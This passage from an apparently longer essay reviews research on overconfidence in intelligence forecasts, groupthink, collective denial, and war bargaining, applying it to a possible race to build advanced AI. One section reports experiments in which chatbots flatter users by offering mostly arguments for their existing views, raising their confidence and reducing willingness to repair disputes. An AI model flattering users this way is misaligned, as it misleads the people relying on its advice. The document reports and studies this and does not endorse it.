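Studies of real intelligence reports have had less consistent results. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts that Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. A typical forecast gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

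The analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their mean Brier score was 0.074. Their main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes could improve the forecasts' calibration by raising every 75% forecast to 90% and every 90% forecast to 100%. An article about the research in Policy Options points out that people who are nearly always right have little room to be overconfident.

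The analysts were underconfident by about 11 percentage points on the harder forecasts and 4 on the easier ones, which suggests that easy questions don't explain their underconfidence. Difficulty usually has the opposite effect, as in Moore and Healy's quizzes, where people overestimated their scores on hard questions. The analysts were also more underconfident on forecasts that mattered more to policymakers. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes examined another 2,013 forecasts. They again found underconfidence and no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

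Some of the analysts' success may still come from writing their own forecasts, since they could leave out matters on which they had little to say, while Friedman's officials had to answer the questions he gave them. Mandel and Barnes also excluded about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcomes were too ambiguous to score. When they gave those forecasts partial credit instead, the mean Brier score rose only to 0.090.

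### American forecasts, good and bad

The American record is mixed. Miller (2021) examined nearly 200 assessments, made by U.S. agencies between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Close to 80% were correct. According to Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*, the share of correct assessments rose from 39% in 1957 to 92% in 1960. Of the judgments that the agencies treated as certain, 6 of 14 proved true in 1957 and 1958, compared with 29 of 31 from 1960 to 1966.

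Most of the early mistakes were false positives, like those in Friedman's survey. The agencies wrongly expected Canada, Sweden, Japan and several other countries to seek nuclear weapons. Miller concludes that the agencies improved by learning from these failures, after finding that new spy satellites, vaguer wording and a change in the countries assessed could not explain the improvement. The sample is effectively smaller than the number of assessments, because West Germany and Japan account for a fifth of them and an agency that misjudged a country once was likely to do so again. Governments deciding whether to race for a decisive AI capability may have fewer chances to learn from mistakes than analysts who return to the same question every year or two.

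Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, found much worse calibration in 99 forecasts from American intelligence reports published between 2012 and 2014. These reports gave the agreed view of experts from several agencies. They expressed likelihood in words, so five other analysts estimated the probabilities those words were meant to convey. The forecast events happened much less often than the estimates implied, except where the estimates were below 20%.

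| Judgments | Stated or inferred probability | Share that proved true |
|---|---|---|
| Officials surveyed by Friedman | 80% | 55% |
| Nuclear assessments, 1957–58 (Miller) | 75% | 35% of 17 |
| Nuclear assessments, 1960–66 (Miller) | 75% | 76% of 33 |
| American reports, 2012–14 (Stastny and Lehner) | 60–80% | 33% of 24 |

In the last row, some of the apparent error in the reports may come from the difficulty of turning someone else's words into a number, as the five readers had to do. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, Mandel (2019) showed that the probabilities the readers inferred were strongly related to their own opinions, which they had given just before reading. Their own forecasts were also more accurate, with a mean Brier score of 0.194 compared with 0.252 for the probabilities they inferred.

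### First impressions and finished reports

Friedman's officials and the Canadian analysts made their judgments under very different conditions. The officials answered a short survey alone, with nothing at stake. Friedman accepts that the survey captures only first intuitions, but argues that these matter because they influence later thinking and because officials in a crisis may have time for little else. The Canadian analysts usually consulted other experts, and a manager reviewed their forecasts, which they had to be able to defend. They also knew that senior officials might act on what they wrote. Mandel and Barnes think this accountability made them cautious.

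Training may make analysts even more cautious. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) point out in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that intelligence agencies warn analysts about overconfidence but hardly mention underconfidence. Mandel and Tetlock worry that analysts respond by lowering their confidence in all their judgments, including those where it was already too low.

Analysts' calibration depends on the type of question as well as on accountability. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel asked 70 Canadian analysts about the populations of large cities. They expected the analysts to be overconfident because nobody would hold them to account for their answers. Before any training, the analysts were overconfident when they had to give a range that they were 90% sure contained the true figure.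 But they were underconfident on true-or-false questions about which of two cities was larger, where they got 80% right. Friedman's officials might therefore have looked better calibrated if he had asked them easier questions.

Leaders may be less cautious than the analysis they receive. Friedman gives the example of the Iraq war, when senior members of the George W. Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks and assumed that American forces could easily stabilise the country.

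Leaders can also misread a cautious forecast. The Canadian analysts' finished reports left out their numbers and used words such as "likely" instead. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that forecasts become substantially less accurate when readers have to decide for themselves what such words mean. Mandel and Barnes add that policymakers who know that their analysts tend to be underconfident may compensate by reading more certainty into a forecast. A leader told that victory in an AI race is "likely" could therefore take this to mean 80% when the analyst meant 60%, and reject an equal split that the analyst's estimate would have favoured.

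## How groups and organisations raise or lower confidence

Review by managers and fellow experts may have made the Canadian analysts too cautious. In other organisations, colleagues have encouraged one another to ignore warnings until a plan failed. A group might therefore correct or worsen an official's misjudgement of a country's chances, depending on how the group works.

### Groupthink and its critics

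The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the term "groupthink" in 1972 for what happens when members of a close group care more about agreeing than about judging their options realistically. His best-known case is the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. President Kennedy and his advisers approved a landing in Cuba by about 1,400 exiles, whom Cuban forces defeated within three days. Arthur Schlesinger, one of the advisers, had objected in writing but said little in the meetings. Janis saw the same failing in the escalation of the Vietnam War. He contrasted both with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Kennedy encouraged many of the same advisers to argue openly and sometimes stayed away from meetings so that they would speak freely.

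Janis thought groupthink most likely in a cohesive group that is cut off from outside experts and has a leader who states a preference early. He also thought it more likely when members have similar backgrounds, follow no set procedure for comparing options and are under stress.

Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) lists Janis's eight symptoms of groupthink. Members believe the group is invulnerable and morally right, explain away warnings together, and hold stereotyped views of outsiders. They press dissenters to conform, keep their own doubts quiet, and take the resulting silence for unanimity. Some act as "mindguards", shielding the group from unwelcome information. Feeling invulnerable will probably lead a group to overrate its own strength, and stereotyping a rival may lead it to underrate the rival's strength.

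Experiments have given this theory only weak support. The management researchers Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller concluded in a 1993 review that most of the favourable evidence came from case studies of decisions already known to have failed. James Esser's 1998 review found that laboratory studies had mostly failed to show that cohesiveness, Janis's main condition, had the effect Janis predicted. In a 1985 experiment by Carrie Leana, members of cohesive groups held back less information than those in less cohesive groups. Leaders who pushed their own view did reduce the number of options groups discussed.

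Roderick Kramer argued in 1998, using records that Janis did not have, that Kennedy and Johnson made their decisions largely to protect their political standing at home. If so, they may have known the risks better than the groupthink account implies. For AI programmes, the evidence that has held up gives more reason to worry about a forceful founder or minister than about staff who get on well.

### When ignoring bad news is contagious

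Bénabou, an economist at Princeton, explains collective delusion without assuming any pressure to conform. In his model, people enjoy looking forward to a good outcome and dread a bad one. When bad news arrives, they either face it or put it out of mind, depending on how their colleagues' choices affect them.

Suppose a company's plan is worth 1 to each employee if it is sound and −1 if it is flawed, and everyone starts out 80% sure that it is sound. They then all learn that it is flawed. Anyone who faces the news stops work on the plan, while anyone who ignores it carries on, at a personal cost of 0.1. A fifth of the plan's effect on an employee comes from their own work and four-fifths from their colleagues' work. While they wait for the result, employees also feel pleasure or dread worth a quarter of whatever they expect. Bénabou's equations then give each employee the following total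 payoffs, if ignoring the news takes no effort:

| The employee's choice | Colleagues face the news | Colleagues ignore the news |
|---|---|---|
| Face the news | 0 | −1.00 |
| Ignore the news | −0.05 | −0.95 |

If colleagues accept the bad news, the plan stops and nobody loses anything. An employee who ignored the news would gain 0.25 from false hope but lose 0.1 from doing the work and 0.2 from its effects, leaving them 0.05 worse off than if they had accepted it.

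If colleagues ignore the news, an employee who faces it still loses 0.8 because of them and suffers another 0.2 of dread beforehand. Ignoring it raises the final loss to 1 and takes 0.1 of effort, but replaces the dread with 0.15 of hope. The hope is weaker than before because habitual deniers know they may have ignored something. Denial is now slightly better for each employee, even though all would be better off if everyone faced the news. Bénabou calls this pattern "Mutually Assured Delusion". An employee working alone, who bore the full effect of their decision, would face the news.

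People stop denying bad news when other people's optimism helps them. Bénabou gives the example of bank staff who keep issuing ordinary mortgages in a mild recession. The loans earn less than before but are still worth making, so colleagues who ignore the recession make it less painful to acknowledge. Staff who keep buying toxic assets make bad news more painful to acknowledge.

The model also implies that beliefs spread down a hierarchy, because a manager's mistakes hurt subordinates more than their mistakes hurt the manager. Worse news may shock people out of denial or, if their fates are closely tied, drive a previously realistic group into it.

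### Staff who own shares

If employees who hold shares in a company racing to build advanced AI learn that it has fallen behind, those who ignore the news will keep working hard. Their work probably still raises the value of everyone's shares, so denial should die out.

A rival's offer of a guaranteed share could reverse this. Colleagues who ignored the company's poor odds would want to reject the offer, and every shareholder would suffer if they succeeded. Anyone who faced the odds would have to face that loss as well, so denial could spread. It could also spread if the bad news was that the company's AI was dangerous, because colleagues who ignored the danger and carried on would increase it. Bénabou's model therefore gives a clearer reason to expect collective denial when it could lead the company to refuse a good deal or cause a catastrophe than when the bad news is only that the company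 is behind.

Bénabou cites several cases in which people with the most at stake stayed confident too long. Employees at the energy company Enron had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its stock, and most never sold, though they could have at nearly any point. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns held 30% of its stock until its last day. Managers who packaged mortgages into securities were also more likely than comparable outsiders to buy a house at the peak of the housing bubble. This suggests that they believed in the market, since people who knew it would crash would not have bought.

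These employees might have been optimistic before they acquired their stakes, but experiments show that stakes can also change beliefs. Mayraz (2011), whose work Bénabou describes, randomly assigned people to be buyers or sellers at a future price. Their predictions varied with what they stood to gain, even though they were paid more for accuracy.

Applying this to AI companies is conjecture. Their employees may be less trapped than the model assumes if they can sell their shares, although Enron shows that people don't always use an exit. The model also assumes that people are risk-neutral, so it can't show how much collective denial it would take to overcome the risk aversion that favours a guaranteed share.

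### Whether groups cancel out bias

A group might correct its members' errors, since one member could object to another's bias. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne tested this with three large group experiments, comparing individuals with groups whose members had equal standing and with groups that had a leader.

One study compared individuals with diverse and homogeneous groups on three biases that make people more hawkish: thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it (reactive devaluation), assuming that an opponent's harmful act was deliberate, and gambling when facing a loss. Both kinds of group were about as biased as individuals. Diverse groups did no better than homogeneous ones and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

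Overconfidence about winning was not among these biases, so the experiments don't show that groups preserve it. Reactive devaluation could still block a deal between rivals who judge their odds correctly, because each might undervalue a fair split the other proposed. Wayne told Harvard University (2022) that the results challenge the idea that groups cure bad decisions. The results equally challenge the groupthink theory, since the groups did no worse than individuals.

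In a later study, *Diplomacy by Committee*, Wayne, Kertzer and two colleagues examined how groups judge an opponent's resolve from costly signals, such as the troop mobilisations that Fearon discusses. That judgment matters for a race because a government that expects its rival to give up soon will also think it is likely to win.

Who belongs to a group may matter more than whether there is a group at all. In a talk at the University of Michigan (2022), Kertzer presented data on 2,881 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. He and his colleagues estimated how hawkish each of 1,073 decision-makers was, and they argue that advisers' attitudes to using force shape what states do, even though the president has the final say.

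An AI laboratory may likewise recruit people who already believe in its approach, and few of them may question its chances of winning. People who gave up other careers to join may also need to believe they chose well. Both ideas are plausible, but the evidence about presidential advisers is about hawkishness and can't show how confident AI researchers are.

### A laboratory that understated its progress

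AI companies also keep much of their work secret and let few outsiders check it, which could leave exaggerated hopes unchallenged. However, the best-documented recent case involves the opposite error.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but estimated the speedup at less than twofold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then examined internal data and interviewed staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the assessment team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold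 when it wrote the August report, although catastrophic risk from its models was low.

Anthropic's managers may not have been as mistaken as the public wording suggests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the report put the speed-up just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a factor of two also matters in Anthropic's safety policy. The company therefore had a reason to be careful about claiming to have reached it. The case is better evidence that a company can understate its progress in public than that its managers were underconfident.

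METR's estimate is uncertain. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team. On the main benchmark measure, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure in informal polls on the company's messaging system, saying that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra argues that the figure is compatible with a doubling of the company's progress, although it looks like an overestimate by comparison. Progress also depends on computing power, which AI assistance does not increase, and new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. By Cotra's rough calculation, researchers would have to work about ten times faster to double the overall pace of progress.

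Outsiders seem to have underestimated the acceleration by more than Anthropic did. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR's own team had not expected it to be substantial, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Secrecy could therefore make a company's rivals overconfident because they can't see how fast it is moving, even if the company judges itself accurately. Anthropic's speed alone does not show who is ahead, since its rivals may have accelerated just as much.

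Outside checks remain limited. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review's publication, though it redacted nothing from it. These restrictions make errors harder for outsiders to find, but they don't show in which direction a company is likely to err.

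### Chatbots that agree with their users

People who would once have tested an idea on a colleague may now test it on a chatbot, which is often more agreeable. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule for sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. Someone might guess that the numbers must increase by two, when they only had to be even. An ordinary chatbot tended to offer more examples that fitted the guess. Its users' confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale, though only 5.9% of them found the rule. When the chatbot gave random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule and confidence fell by 56.8 points.

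Batista and Griffiths show that even a perfectly logical chatbot user would become overconfident if they mistook hand-picked examples for independent evidence. But everyone in the experiment used some kind of chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without one.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran a larger experiment that included decisions without AI. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included investments, forecasts and bargaining-style games. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked to a chatbot for a few minutes. The standard chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a user's initial view than against it, but it still brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann also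 surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the chatbot to drive these people further apart.

Users became more confident that they had made the best decision, but some of that confidence was justified, because their answers also became more accurate on problems with a correct solution. Making the chatbot more flattering weakened the convergence but did not push people further apart than they would have been with no advice. If rival leaders asked such chatbots who was ahead, their estimates might move closer together even as each leader became more certain. This is a large extrapolation from short conversations about small sums, especially if a laboratory's leaders consult a model their own staff trained.

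Chatbots may do more harm when people ask about a personal dispute. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments in which 1,604 people considered hypothetical disputes or discussed real ones of their own. Those who received agreeable advice became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship than those whose chatbot was less agreeable. Among rival leaders, this effect could block a deal, as biased ideas of fairness did in the bargaining experiments.

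## What the record of past wars shows

The experiments described so far involved small sums, and Friedman surveyed officials about facts rather than their own country's chances of winning a war. Leaders who went to war had to judge those chances with far more at stake, and some left records of what they expected. But readers of those records know how the war ended, so they tend to judge a leader's confidence by whether that leader's side won.

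### Two wars and two crises

Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Who dares wins* (2004), uses the same four cases as *Overconfidence and War*. It compares two crises that became wars, the First World War and Vietnam, with two that did not. The Munich crisis of 1938 ended when Britain and France let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended when the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its nuclear missiles from Cuba.

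Johnson includes the peaceful crises to isolate the effect of positive illusions. If leaders had illusions before the wars but not in the other two crises, the illusions may help explain why only the former ended in war. *US fights not for freedom* (Palaima, 2005), a review of Johnson's book, lists the signs he looks for: leaders overestimate their own side, underestimate the enemy and neglect intelligence, and both sides are optimistic. Johnson expects open debate and constitutional checks to restrain these illusions.

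During the Vietnam War, Walt Rostow, an adviser to President Lyndon Johnson, suppressed a government report arguing that bombing North Vietnam would not work, and Johnson never saw it. This is a useful example of neglected intelligence because the warning came before the failure. It also shows how hard it is to separate bias from ignorance, since Johnson may have been too hopeful simply because his adviser kept the bad news from him.

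Johnson concludes that illusions had a substantial influence in the two wars and that leaders kept them in check in the two crises. He considers other explanations for each case, such as groupthink, missing information and domestic politics. Palaima thinks these explanations still leave room for positive illusions as a factor, which is a much weaker claim than that illusions decided whether there was a war.

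Four cases are too few to rule out coincidence. If leaders had illusions in exactly two of the four crises, and illusions had nothing to do with war, there would still be a one in six chance that those two crises were the ones that ended in war. Even that figure assumes that whoever judged the leaders' confidence didn't know which crises had ended in war.

The cases also differ in that a war over Cuba could have become nuclear. Jervis (1988) points out in *War and Misperception* that when even surrender is better than war, leaders who keep control of their forces have no reason to start one. The two sides together stood to lose so much from fighting that even very optimistic rivals could have reached a deal, so the peaceful ending is weak evidence of how optimistic they were.

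Munich counts as an avoided war only if the case ends in 1938, because Britain and France were at war with Germany within a year. *Optimism in War*, an article in the history magazine American Heritage, reports that British and French generals badly underestimated their chances against Hitler between 1936 and 1939. Their pessimism made concessions more attractive, as the overconfidence hypothesis would predict, but because they misjudged the odds, Munich is a poor example of good judgment preserving peace.

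In *Strategic Instincts* (2020), Johnson returned to the Munich crisis and argued that biases can be useful as well as harmful. According to Blumstein's (2021) review, the book treats appeasement as a disaster that leaders might have avoided by more readily attributing Hitler's behaviour to his motives. Johnson's two accounts are compatible, since a bias can make war more likely and still be useful against an enemy determined to fight.

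Jervis finds conflicting evidence about whether those involved in the First World War expected to win, though it looks like the strongest of the four cases because they all expected a short war. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, and the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, made gloomy predictions, but it is unclear whether these were their considered views. A statistical analysis of internal government memoranda also found pessimism, but its methods have problems.

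Jervis thinks the leaders of 1914 might well have held back if they had known the fighting would last four years. Their clearest mistake was therefore to underestimate the cost of the war. In the bargaining formula, that mistake can rule out a deal even if both sides are right about who would win.

### Optimism before every war

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera claims in *Causes of War* (1999) that at least some false optimism about relative power came before every major war since 1740 (quoted in Johnson 2023, *The War Puzzle Revisited*). Van Evera surveyed thirty wars, from the Peloponnesian War to the Persian Gulf War of 1991.

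He describes two ways false hopes of victory cause wars. First, states fight wars they will lose, when they would have settled if they had foreseen defeat. Second, optimistic states enter more crises and take more risks in them. Such a state may think its rival is too weak to fight, dismiss the rival's threats as bluff, and push until it starts a war neither side wanted.

The claim that false optimism came before every major war leaves out the crises that ended peacefully, so it doesn't show whether false optimism makes war more likely. Suppose 20 of 100 crises led to war, and false optimism came before all 20 wars. If 16 of the 80 peaceful crises also involved false optimism, more than half of the crises with false optimism led to war. If all 80 did, only 20% of the crises with false optimism led to war, the same rate as for crises in general.

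Van Evera considers false optimism common, so there may well have been a lot of it in crises that ended peacefully too. He knows the rule that a theory of war should also be tested on cases of peace, but says he has never found it useful. His case studies don't test the hypothesis about false optimism. Stam (2001), reviewing the book, notes that the case studies cover three of its other hypotheses, and judges even those tests less successful than the theory.

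The standard of "at least some" false optimism is also easy to meet. A single overconfident minister might be enough, even if the two governments were not both optimistic. Since most wars have a loser, a historian can nearly always find somebody who expected too much. A Hoover Institution article on Blainey's work quotes his complaint that blaming wars on misunderstanding was "a description masquerading as an explanation," because some nation had misjudged its bargaining power before every war.

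Jervis points out that a single defeat doesn't prove that the loser misjudged its chances. Finding out whether a leader misjudges the chances of winning takes a large number of judgments, and few leaders start enough wars to provide them.

### Secret allies

Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub avoid part of this problem in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), a statistical study of when conflicts begin. Governments rarely leave a record of the odds they gave themselves, so Bas and Schub instead use secret alliances, which historians can now observe but rivals at the time could not. A state with a secret ally knows that it is stronger than its opponent realizes.

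Suppose two states would be evenly matched if each fought alone, and each has a secret ally whose help would raise its chance of winning to 65%. Neither knows about the other's ally, so their estimates add up to 130%. With linear utility, they can't reach a deal unless the combined costs of fighting are at least 30% of the prize. If only one has a secret ally, the estimates add up to 115%, and costs of 15% are enough.

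Bas and Schub found that conflict was more likely when secret alliances gave states incompatible estimates of their chances of winning. This is better evidence than a list of losers who had expected to win, because secret alliances exist whether or not a war follows, so researchers don't have to infer the source of the optimism from the outcome.

The study supports the idea that disagreement about strength causes conflict, but it doesn't show that anyone was biased. A government with a powerful secret ally ought to be more confident, and an opponent who doesn't know about the alliance can't take it into account. Both may be reasoning well from what they know, as in Fearon's private-information explanation of war. States may also look for secret allies because they already expect a war, in which case secret alliances and conflict would occur together even if the alliances didn't change anyone's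 estimate of strength.

### Whether known biases favour hawks

In *Why Hawks Win* (2007), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon listed the biases that psychologists had found in the laboratory over forty years. They asked how each would affect a leader choosing between hawks, who favour force, and doves, who favour negotiation, and were surprised to find that every bias on their list favoured hawks.

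Only some of the biases that can lead to war concern the chance of winning. *Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon 2009), a longer version of the argument, discusses seven biases, and positive illusions are one of them. People also, for example, attribute an opponent's hostile acts to its character rather than its circumstances, and assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious. Either mistake could lead to war even between rivals who agree about the odds.

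Another of the seven biases is that people who avoid risk when they stand to gain often seek it when they face a loss. Most people would rather take a 90% chance of losing $1,000 than lose $890 for certain, although the gamble loses $900 on average. The assumption that cautious actors prefer a guaranteed share may therefore not hold. A government that already thinks of AI leadership as its own might see an equal split as losing half, and gamble to avoid that loss even if it doesn't overrate its chances.

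Kahneman and Renshon admit that nobody can prove a bias was at fault in any particular decision, and they worry that hindsight makes past leaders' errors look more obvious than they were. Optimism can also support the doves' case, since leaders may be too hopeful about negotiations. Optimism may be weaker in some countries than in others. One study they cite found that Japanese people were much less prone to unrealistic optimism than Canadians.

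Kahneman and Renshon's historical examples are less careful. They wrote that almost every decision-maker in the First World War predicted a fairly quick and easy victory, which is hard to reconcile with the mixed evidence that Jervis describes. They also wrote that there are optimistic generals before every military conflict, usually on both sides.

American Heritage offers several counterexamples. Ludwig von Benedek, the Austrian general who faced the Prussians in 1866, probably underestimated his chances. In the American Civil War, politicians in Washington expected an easy win in the first major battle, but the Union general George McClellan then repeatedly overestimated the enemy. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, many people predicted a harder fight against the Iraqi army than the Americans had. The American government's great mistake was to underestimate how hard it would be to build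 a decent state afterwards.

These examples refute the claim about every conflict, but they don't rule out a tendency with exceptions. American Heritage picked its cases to make a point, just as Kahneman and Renshon did, and neither counted how often leaders were too hopeful or too gloomy. An economist's blog post, *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases*, suggests the fairer method of checking, for each bias, whether it could also favour doves.

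Renshon says in Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War* that he and Kahneman don't think biases are the main explanation for decisions to go to war.

### Ukraine and Iran

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 looks like a clear case of overconfidence. Johnson argues that Russia overestimated its own forces and underestimated Ukraine's resistance, the sanctions that followed and the help Ukraine would get from its allies.

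Most of this list describes what went wrong, not what the Kremlin expected. The attempt to seize Kyiv at the start of the war is better evidence, because Russia planned it before knowing the result and would probably have planned differently if it had expected a long fight. Johnson also acknowledges that many outside observers expected a quick Russian victory. They had no reason to flatter the Russian army, so their mistake suggests that the evidence available in early 2022 was misleading. Russian leaders may have been more optimistic than those observers, but showing this would require their private estimates.

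The war in Ukraine shows mutual optimism only if Ukraine also expected to do well. An invaded country may resist even when it expects to lose, because surrender would be worse.

Johnson adds that Russia exaggerated the threat to its security. He thinks that people are too positive about themselves and too negative about others, so states overestimate both the threats they face and their ability to deal with them. He expects the United States and China to make both errors about each other. These errors are compatible, since leaders can believe that a rival is both hostile and weak. But a theory that allows for both excessive hope and excessive fear can fit almost any war, so testing it requires evidence from before the decision to fight that shows which of the two moved the leaders.

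The American and Israeli war with Iran in 2026 offers a little more of that evidence. In March, during the war, the political scientist Monica Duffy Toft wrote that American officials had dismissed warnings that it would disrupt the oil market. Energy Secretary Chris Wright pointed out that prices had barely moved during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Iran then used cheap drones to close the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Insurers and shipping companies stayed away after only a few strikes.

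Wright made his prediction before the event, which is an advantage, but he made it publicly, and an energy secretary has good reason to sound calm about oil prices. The prediction was also about the cost of the war rather than the chance of winning it.

Toft blames overconfidence from recent success, especially the quick American intervention in Venezuela in January 2026. She argues that clean victories make the next opponent seem just as manageable. This fits what Moore and Healy found about people who do better than they expected. The timing fits too, but one success followed by one mistake can't show that the success caused the mistake.

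Toft scores leaders on a "hubris/humility index," which rises as they overestimate themselves, underestimate the enemy and dismiss uncertainty. She gave the Trump administration a high score, but only after its plans had run into trouble. The index would test whether overconfidence leads to war if someone scored governments before their wars and also scored governments that decided not to fight.

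Some of Toft's own evidence points to missing information rather than overconfidence. The United States has had no embassy in Tehran since 1979 and relied on intelligence sources of doubtful quality. It didn't know that Iran had rebuilt and dispersed much of its military strength since the previous summer. Iran had good reason to hide this, as Japan had reason to hide its war plans from Russia in 1904. Being surprised by the use of drones is harder to excuse, since the United States had spent four years watching Ukraine use them against a stronger enemy.

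### Fighting because time is running out

Commitment problems are the main competing explanation for wars. A state that expects its position to worsen may attack even if it is realistic or pessimistic about its chances.

If a state values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and the best settlement it can rely on at 0.1, its break-even probability is 10%, and it will fight whenever it thinks its chance of winning is higher than that. Jervis describes Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 in similar terms. Japan could avoid war only by giving up its domination of China, which its leaders equated with sacrificing their national survival. They overestimated their chances because they wrongly believed that the United States would accept defeat in a limited war, but Jervis doesn't think they needed to expect victory in order to attack.

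Jervis says something similar about Germany in 1914. German leaders hoped that Britain would stay neutral, but it didn't. He thinks they would probably have gone to war even if they had known they would face Britain, France and Russia together, because they believed that their position was getting worse and that a quick victory would soon be impossible.

Vietnam is one of Johnson's two examples of illusions leading to war, but even there American leaders said they were fighting out of fear. They expected defeat to bring communist gains across Southeast Asia and make the United States look weak elsewhere. Jervis argues that neither happened. If he is right, the leaders had exaggerated the harm of backing down, which would have made them willing to fight with a lower chance of winning.

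Van Evera attributes nine major wars since 1756 to shifts in power, or to false beliefs about such shifts, and about seven since 1740 to the advantage of moving first. These counts are compatible with his claim about false optimism because he can attribute the same war to more than one cause. He lists the First World War among those caused by first-move advantages, for example, and his claim about optimism covers it too. He also thinks states often imagine or exaggerate these dangers. More accurate beliefs might therefore avert some preventive wars, but they would have to be about the future balance of power rather than who would win today.

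Jervis weighs the two explanations by asking whether leaders would still have fought if they had known the truth. This is a sensible method, though he admits that it can't give conclusive answers. The answer also depends on whose beliefs one corrects. In 1904, correcting Japan's estimate would have changed little, because Japan was hardly optimistic. Its navy expected to lose half its ships, and Japan attacked partly because its military position was getting worse. But a Russian government that knew how strong Japan was might have offered terms that Japan could accept. Japan's fear and Russia's overconfidence may both have been necessary for the war.

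Fear can also produce overconfidence. Jervis suggests that leaders who see no hope in diplomacy and expect to grow weaker may exaggerate their chance of winning now, because otherwise they would have to admit that they have no way out. If this is common, historians will find that optimism preceded many wars without being their original cause, and correcting the leaders' estimates would not remove the fear that led to them.

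## Fighting and racing as ways of learning who is stronger

Russia's leaders learned how strong Japan was by fighting it. Several political scientists have theorized that rivals fight because they disagree about who is stronger, get evidence from each battle, and stop once they agree closely enough to settle. If rivals in a race to build advanced AI learn in the same way, overconfidence might start the race without sustaining it to the end.

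### How battles bring rivals to agree

Wagner (2000) points out in *Bargaining and War* that nearly all wars end because the states agree to stop, not because one of them can no longer fight. A theory of war therefore has to explain what changes between the first battle and the settlement.

*The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) models two states that fight one battle at a time and exchange offers in between. One state doesn't know whether its opponent is weak, moderately strong or very strong, but it can learn from battle results and from how the opponent responds to offers. Neither state can fake a battle result, though luck affects it. Responses to offers can reveal more, because turning down a decent offer signals that the opponent is strong enough to keep fighting, but a weak opponent may turn one down as a bluff.

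In Slantchev's solution, a weak opponent accepts the first offer. A moderately strong one refuses, fights a battle and then proposes terms that the other side accepts. A very strong one demands far too much, fights a second battle and then gets a better offer. The two sides can settle once they agree on the odds, such as 60 to 40, even if they don't agree on who would eventually win. In a 2006 note under the same title, Slantchev corrected an error in how the proof calculated one side's beliefs.

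In the model, a state can also have reason to fight without being optimistic. A weak state that knows it would lose a long war can gain from a short one if its opponent thinks it might be strong and offers more to end the fighting. A laboratory that expected to lose an AI race might likewise enter it for a while to win a larger share, so entering would not prove that it was overconfident.

Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, assume that rivals lack a common prior. They defended this assumption against criticism from Fey and Ramsay in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* (2006). This version of the theory is the closest to overconfidence. Both sides revise their beliefs after each battle until those beliefs are close enough for them to settle. In the model, a new dispute is less likely to lead to fighting after a long war than after a short one,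 presumably because the rivals have learned more about each other.

But learning can take a long time. Fearon and Jin's *Armed Conflict Bargaining* (2021) models a government that makes offers to rebels while fighting them. If the government is unsure only how hard the rebels find the war to bear, it raises its offers quickly and the two sides settle almost at once. If it is unsure how strong the rebels are, the war can last for years. Robert Powell's 2004 model found a similar contrast, but assumed that both sides would honour any deal.

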